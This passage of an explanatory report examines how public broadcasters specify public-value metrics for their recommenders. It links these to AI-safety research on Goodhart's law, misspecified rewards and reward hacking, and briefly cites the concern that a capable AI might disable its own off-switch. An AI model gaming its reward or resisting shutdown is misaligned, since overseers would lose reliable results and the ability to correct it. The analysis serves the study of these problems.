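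A recommender would therefore need a list of important and niche topics that somebody kept up to date. One participant was sure that "in Ekstra Bladet, nobody will do that". The staff suggested using AI to make the list, but they wanted to understand exactly how each metric worked, and an AI-made list would make that harder.

The metrics also left out the most distinctive parts of the newspaper's mission, such as challenging authority and giving "a voice to the little guy". The staff ended up with measures of topic mix, surprise, niche interests, newsworthiness, paid content, age and the fit between glamour pictures and their habitual viewers, none of which concerns power. Vrijenhoek observes that participants mostly kept to familiar concepts, and that a recommender that reflects editors' choices does not necessarily benefit society. A public broadcaster would want different metrics, but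 it would face the same regress with words such as "distinctive" or "impartial".

### Can outsiders check the result?

Vrijenhoek nevertheless argues that writing a metric is worthwhile because it forces an organisation to state what it cares about. Outsiders can then examine its choices without access to the code. The workshops support this, since the staff discovered that hard news was a poor measure of newsworthiness only after somebody had calculated it.

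VRT's taste score shows how a public broadcaster's metric can be open to challenge. Anyone can object that it treats football as equal to documentaries, and the regulator can ask whether the score is rising. By contrast, the BBC promised in 2024 to build its algorithms around "impartiality, breadth and depth", a commitment that is difficult to criticise but also difficult to check.

But a flexible metric can be fitted to whatever the organisation already does, a risk that Vrijenhoek acknowledges. On the unnamed German platform that de Zoeten and colleagues studied, the editors' recommendations were far from the mix of videos available, with a RADio score of 0.49, but scored only 0.15 when compared with what users clicked on in their own searches. A broadcaster could publish the second figure, say that it respects its audience's wishes, and appear well calibrated without changing its recommendations.

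Publishing the score helps only if critics can see and challenge the reference. The score means more if the broadcaster fixed the reference before calculating it, and more still if someone else had a say in the choice. The Flemish contract set VRT a duty but let the broadcaster define the score and its editors choose the categories, so VRT partly set the standard by which it was judged. The regulator could still ask for a separate category for public affairs programmes, a request too specific to make of a broadcaster that had promised only breadth.

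## What do these cases show about specifying goals for optimising systems?

VRT's taste score is a proxy for the broader taste the Flemish government wanted viewers to acquire. AI researchers have studied what happens when a system optimises a proxy, and much of their work applies to broadcasters, although the systems they worry about usually optimise much harder than a recommender does.

### Goodhart's law and misspecified rewards

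Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a poorer guide to what people care about once they make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of school tests. If schools use test scores to decide whether pupils move up, teachers start "teaching to the test", and a score no longer means what it did before.

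In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores what it does. The reward is misspecified if it differs from what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when a system does well by this proxy reward and badly by the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat-racing game in which the software spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. People also exploit proxies, as when some universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

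### Omission and gaming

A target can fail because it omits part of the goal. ZDF's four metrics don't measure impartiality, so a less balanced recommender would score just as well. A target can also fail through gaming, where the system satisfies it in a way nobody intended, as the boat did.

Stray and colleagues list content validity, which means that a metric captures all the relevant parts of a concept, among the tests of a good measurement. A metric that omits a relevant part fails this test even before anybody optimises it. Gaming requires some optimisation, and omissions make it easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimising a proxy that covers only some of the relevant features can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Their proof assumes that each further gain in the measured features adds less value and requires giving up more of the unmeasured ones. Coverage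 probably behaves like this. Recommending the first hundred neglected programmes deprives viewers of little, but recommending the last hundred may displace programmes they would have valued far more.

The broadcasters' remit included viewpoint, quality and importance, but their software mostly left them out. Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few organisations had built recommenders that reflect diversity as a normative value, partly because of the gap between journalistic values and the available metrics.

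None of the sources reports that a broadcaster's recommender gamed a public value metric. The success of ARD's random list suggests that gaming such metrics would be easy, but ARD calculated them only after making the recommendations and did not train its models on them. The closest case is at TV 2, where re-ranking to reduce popularity bias also reduced the number of different films users saw. Even there, the software followed its formula, which had no term for that number. The lack of reported gaming provides little reassurance because hardly any broadcaster has optimised strongly for these metrics.

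### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a proxy could make the true result worse. They call a way of behaving a policy. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

so that moving from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because the robot can never raise it by doing less valuable work. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as together they matter no more than any single thing in the reward. The broadcasters'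 metrics seem to fail this test, because impartiality, quality and importance together surely matter more to a remit than coverage does.

Getting the order right is not enough either if a system can mix policies. Suppose a broadcaster can show one of three pages, and its metric ranks them correctly:

| Page | True public value | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A recommender that shows page A on 60% of visits and page C on 40% has an average true value of 6 and an average metric of 6. One that always shows page B has a true value of 5 and a metric of 8, so the worse policy scores higher on the metric. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward gives all policies the same score.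 If the system has a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy outside these two cases. They concluded that designers must limit the possible policies, limit the optimisation, or use methods that don't optimise a reward.

A broadcaster that picks one of three finished models is choosing among only three policies. The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists for that choice, but not that coverage is one. A recommender trained to maximise coverage could choose among far more lists.

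The definition is strict, as its inventors admit. One unlikely pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even though the proxy may never cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition that suits broadcasters better. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the existing policy, and hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the existing one. A broadcaster would then ask whether the new recommender serves the remit worse than the old one. Among ordinary pages, those with more varied genres may well inform people better, but the correlation can break down among pages that software has selected for variety.

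*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. A broadcaster could try something similar by having editors compare the new recommender's lists with the old recommender's, then correcting the score wherever it disagrees with the editors' judgements.

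### Weight, rule or audit

There are three places to put a value such as public value. Engineers can make it a weighted term in the objective, impose it as a constraint, or use it in an audit, a check for which nobody optimises the system. The differences show up in Maya's page, which has two places and three candidates. The public value figures are invented, and the score is

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × public value

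| Programme | Relevance | Public value | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New crime series | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Football highlights | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Documentary on water companies | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The documentary scores the same as the football when 0.38 × (1 − w) = 0.50 × w, so w = 0.38 / 0.88 = 0.43. It overtakes the crime series at w = 0.72 / 1.12 = 0.64. Setting the weight at 0.45 instead of 0.40 therefore puts the documentary on Maya's page. As with α in re-ranking, the formula doesn't determine which weight is right, so choosing one is a value judgement.

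The effect of the weight also depends on the scale of the ratings. If raters avoid extremes and give the three programmes 0.55, 0.50 and 0.75 for public value, the programmes' order by public value stays the same, but the documentary needs a weight of 0.60 to beat the football. A manager who announces that public value counts for half of the ranking has therefore not specified which programmes will appear on the page.

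Software could instead learn how much weight to give each objective. Stray and colleagues describe 2020 work in which Milli and others at Twitter inferred the relative value of viewing, liking and sharing a post from users' occasional use of a "see less often" button. But the researchers first had to decide that the button showed what users really valued. A broadcaster that learned its weights from editors' choices or return visits would likewise be making a value judgement when it chose that signal.

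Suppose the recommender instead ranks by relevance under the constraint that one of the two places must go to a programme with a public value of at least 0.80. Maya gets the crime series and the documentary. By the click estimates in the first section, this loses about 4.6 clicks per 100 viewers, because 3.3% would click on the documentary and 7.9% on the football. The documentary would stay on her page even if its relevance to her fell to 0.05, whereas a recommender using a weight of 0.5 would then drop it.

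A weight and a constraint also help different people. Suppose Ruth's scores are the same as Maya's except that the documentary's relevance to her is 0.50. A weight of 0.3 puts the documentary on Ruth's page but not on Maya's, so programmes with public value go first to people who were already close to choosing them. Under the constraint both women get the documentary, and the broadcaster loses more clicks from Maya than from Ruth. A broadcaster with a duty to serve everyone has a reason to prefer the constraint.

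The constraint also has weaknesses. A programme scoring 0.79 gets no help, and one scoring 0.99 gets no more than one scoring 0.80. The recommender will also fill the place with the most clickable programme that qualifies. If the rule only requires a documentary, that could be *Celebrity homes*. Constraints are therefore best for things people can define clearly, such as ARD's rule against news more than 48 hours old. Schjøtt Hansen and Helberger, in *AI4Media Results in Brief*, a summary of a workshop with media organisations, suggest deciding at the start which values are negotiable. Constraints suit the non-negotiable ones, and the BBC's approval threshold is a constraint on a whole recommender. Weights suit values that a broadcaster is willing to trade off, as NPO does with its public value score.

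Lu, Dumitrache and Graus's *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (2020) reports a test with 1,108 opted-in readers of the Dutch financial newspaper FD's website. One group got articles ranked by the recommender's usual score. For the other group, the ranking combined that score with a weighted boost for recent articles, to make the selection more dynamic. The lists did become more dynamic. Serendipity and diversity also rose slightly but significantly, while coverage did not change significantly. This is a better result than more dynamic lists alone, because nobody had tuned the ranking to raise the other measures.

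That independence is the main advantage of an audit. Its weakness is that the recommender can keep ranking by relevance even if Maya's page fails the audit every week.

An audit can also become an objective unintentionally, when a team tries many versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the versions are equally good, but each audit score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest of three scores will overstate quality by about 0.85 points, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5. The team should therefore repeat the audit with new editors and new pages before believing the result.

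### From a value to a product change

Stray and colleagues, who include researchers from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC as well as Helberger and Vrijenhoek, explain how a company might build a value into a recommender. They reject the idea that it is enough to avoid harm. A news recommender that never promotes falsehoods still needs some basis for choosing among true stories. Their example is a news service that wants its users to understand several political perspectives, and the work has seven steps:

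1. Study unintended consequences, such as people rejecting opposing views.
2. Develop a metric. Raters judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, and engineers train a model to predict these judgements.
3. Compare designs, such as a new ranking or links to other viewpoints below each article.
4. Build the change. This is harder than usual because diversity belongs to a list, while most rankers score one item at a time.
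5. Test it on past data and live users, and negotiate with colleagues if another measure falls.
6. Set guardrails, which limit how far later changes may reduce diversity.
7. Monitor the recommendations and their effects on people, and ask whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

The broadcasters' published work mostly concerns steps 2 to 5, and guardrails deserve more of their attention. Suppose a new ranking raises diversity from 0.60 to 0.66, and over the next year the team makes twelve small changes that each gain some clicks and lower diversity by 0.005. Every change looks harmless in its own A/B test, but together they cancel the whole gain. A guardrail that blocks any change taking diversity below 0.64 would stop the fifth one. It constrains the engineers rather than the recommender, so it works even if the ranking formula does not include diversity.

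Step 7 is the hardest. The plan assumes that users see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for both assumptions mixed. They also acknowledge that there is no widely agreed process for deciding which values take priority. Public broadcasters are better placed than most companies to make that decision because they already have a remit, a board and sometimes a regulator for settling such questions, although the answers have seldom been in terms an engineer can use.

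### Language models as judges

Viewpoint, depth and importance were left out of the metrics partly because nobody had labelled articles for them. Language models can now do this cheaply. Mel and Noir's *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) tested this for the European Broadcasting Union on a news exchange that takes in about 2,000 stories a day. Senior editors from public broadcasters had defined four criteria: in-depth analysis, cross-border relevance, diversity (stories about under-reported communities) and forward-looking reporting. Eight language models and 27 editors rated the same 30 articles in English. The models had to give their reasons before each score so that journalists could examine them.

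Mel and Noir measured how reliable the editors' average rating was, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can convert this into the reliability of a single editor with a standard formula if we guess that each average combined 15 editors:

| Criterion | Average of the editors | One editor, if 15 took part |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.20 |
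| Forward-looking | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Editors as a group could tell diverse stories from others, but one editor's diversity rating would be a poor guide to the group's. A model that predicts the group's average could therefore be more useful than a single editor on duty. The two best models each chose four of the editors' top five articles and the three weakest each chose two, while random choice would match 0.83 on average. The models were closer to the editors on depth and cross-border relevance than on the other two criteria, and often rated diversity lower than the editors did. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can agree closely with editors who disagree with each other about what "forward-looking" means.

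Mel and Noir want editors to use the ratings as a threshold, which is a constraint. The test is weaker evidence of what would happen if a service promoted the five highest-rated stories out of 2,000 each day. The models sometimes overrated the depth of short or simply structured articles. There are few such errors among 30 articles, but many of the top stories in a list of 2,000 will rank high because the model overrated them. Editors could check for this by rating a sample of the promoted stories without seeing the model's scores.

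*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed ordered entirely by a language model's scores. GPT-4o rated posts on X from 0 to 6 for how strongly they expressed each of 19 basic human values from a psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. Users gave each value a weight from −1 to 1. A post's score is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, one point of tradition adds as much to the score as four points of personal security. On 4,562 posts labelled by people, the model's ratings differed from the consensus by 0.95 points on average, and an individual person's by 1.07.

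The researchers then showed people two versions of their own feed and asked which one followed the chosen values. Guessing would be right half the time. When they ranked by one of the person's strongest values, 141 participants were right in 76% of trials. In a second experiment, 250 participants set the weights themselves. Those who adjusted one value were right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who adjusted more than one.

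If a broadcaster adds weighted terms for several parts of its remit, such as education, regional programmes, balance and culture, each term will have less visible influence, and even the people who set the weights may not recognise the result. Linear weights also can't express conditions, such as wanting caring posts only when the subject is political. A broadcaster could copy the test by asking its editors to tell the public value page from the ordinary one. If they can't do so more often than chance, the weights are probably not achieving much that editors care about. The experiments showed that people could recognise the new feeds, not that the feeds were better for them.

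### Written principles

Unlike a score, which covers only what somebody has put into it, a written principle can apply to cases nobody foresaw. AI developers increasingly rely on such principles to guide language models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The revised document is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired much of its detailed style guidance. It kept firm boundaries, within which developers direct their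 applications and users direct the model's work. The revised Model Spec combines constraints with judgement and has no formula for adding up the five values.

The BBC's editors already apply broad terms such as "impartial" from their guidelines. A language model could in principle do the same by reading a page of recommendations and assessing whether it treats the water bill fairly, which no intra-list diversity formula can do. This would address omission, because "impartial" covers viewpoints, tone and missing speakers without a separate metric for each.

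A written specification would not remove the proxy, because developers still have to train a model to follow the text, and training needs some signal of whether the model does. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. The principles also need examples to settle what they mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. BBC staff would agree not to recommend a comedy about drowning beside a report of a drowned child, but the guidelines are much less help in choosing between a popular, one-sided film about water companies and a fair debate that few will finish.

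Principles are also harder to check from outside, since the Flemish regulator can recalculate a taste score but not "good judgement". A broadcaster that used a language model in this way would need a fixed set of hard cases, with editors' answers written down beforehand, and should not train the model on them. The BBC's lists of troublesome items would be a good start.

### Where the comparison is weak

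A public broadcaster's closed catalogue limits the harm its worst page could do. A bad objective can do much more damage in a language model, which can write things nobody has reviewed, or in a software agent, which can take actions. This difference in risk will shrink if the BBC opens iPlayer to outside creators, who could learn to write descriptions that score well. Creators would then be gaming the measure, as the universities did, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

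Broadcasters also optimise mildly. Choosing among three models, or letting a bandit fill one row, puts far less pressure on a metric than training a system for millions of steps. Most recommenders predict a user's immediate response and don't plan ahead. Stray and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods that would plan a sequence of recommendations over days or weeks. These methods could suit a duty of balance, since the system could follow one side of an argument with the other. But they would also optimise much harder, and in several simulations recommenders that pursued engagement made users' preferences more polarised. The broadcasters' experience so far gives little evidence of how well diversity metrics would work in such a system.

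Finally, editors can switch a recommender off, override it with a rule, or fill the row by hand. Skalse and colleagues cite the concern that a capable AI system might disable its own off-switch, which a row of recommendations cannot do. Editorial control protects well against gaming, because a page of random programmes would look odd to anyone who opened the app. It protects much less well against omission, because a page that leaves out one side of an argument looks normal and gives editors no reason to intervene.
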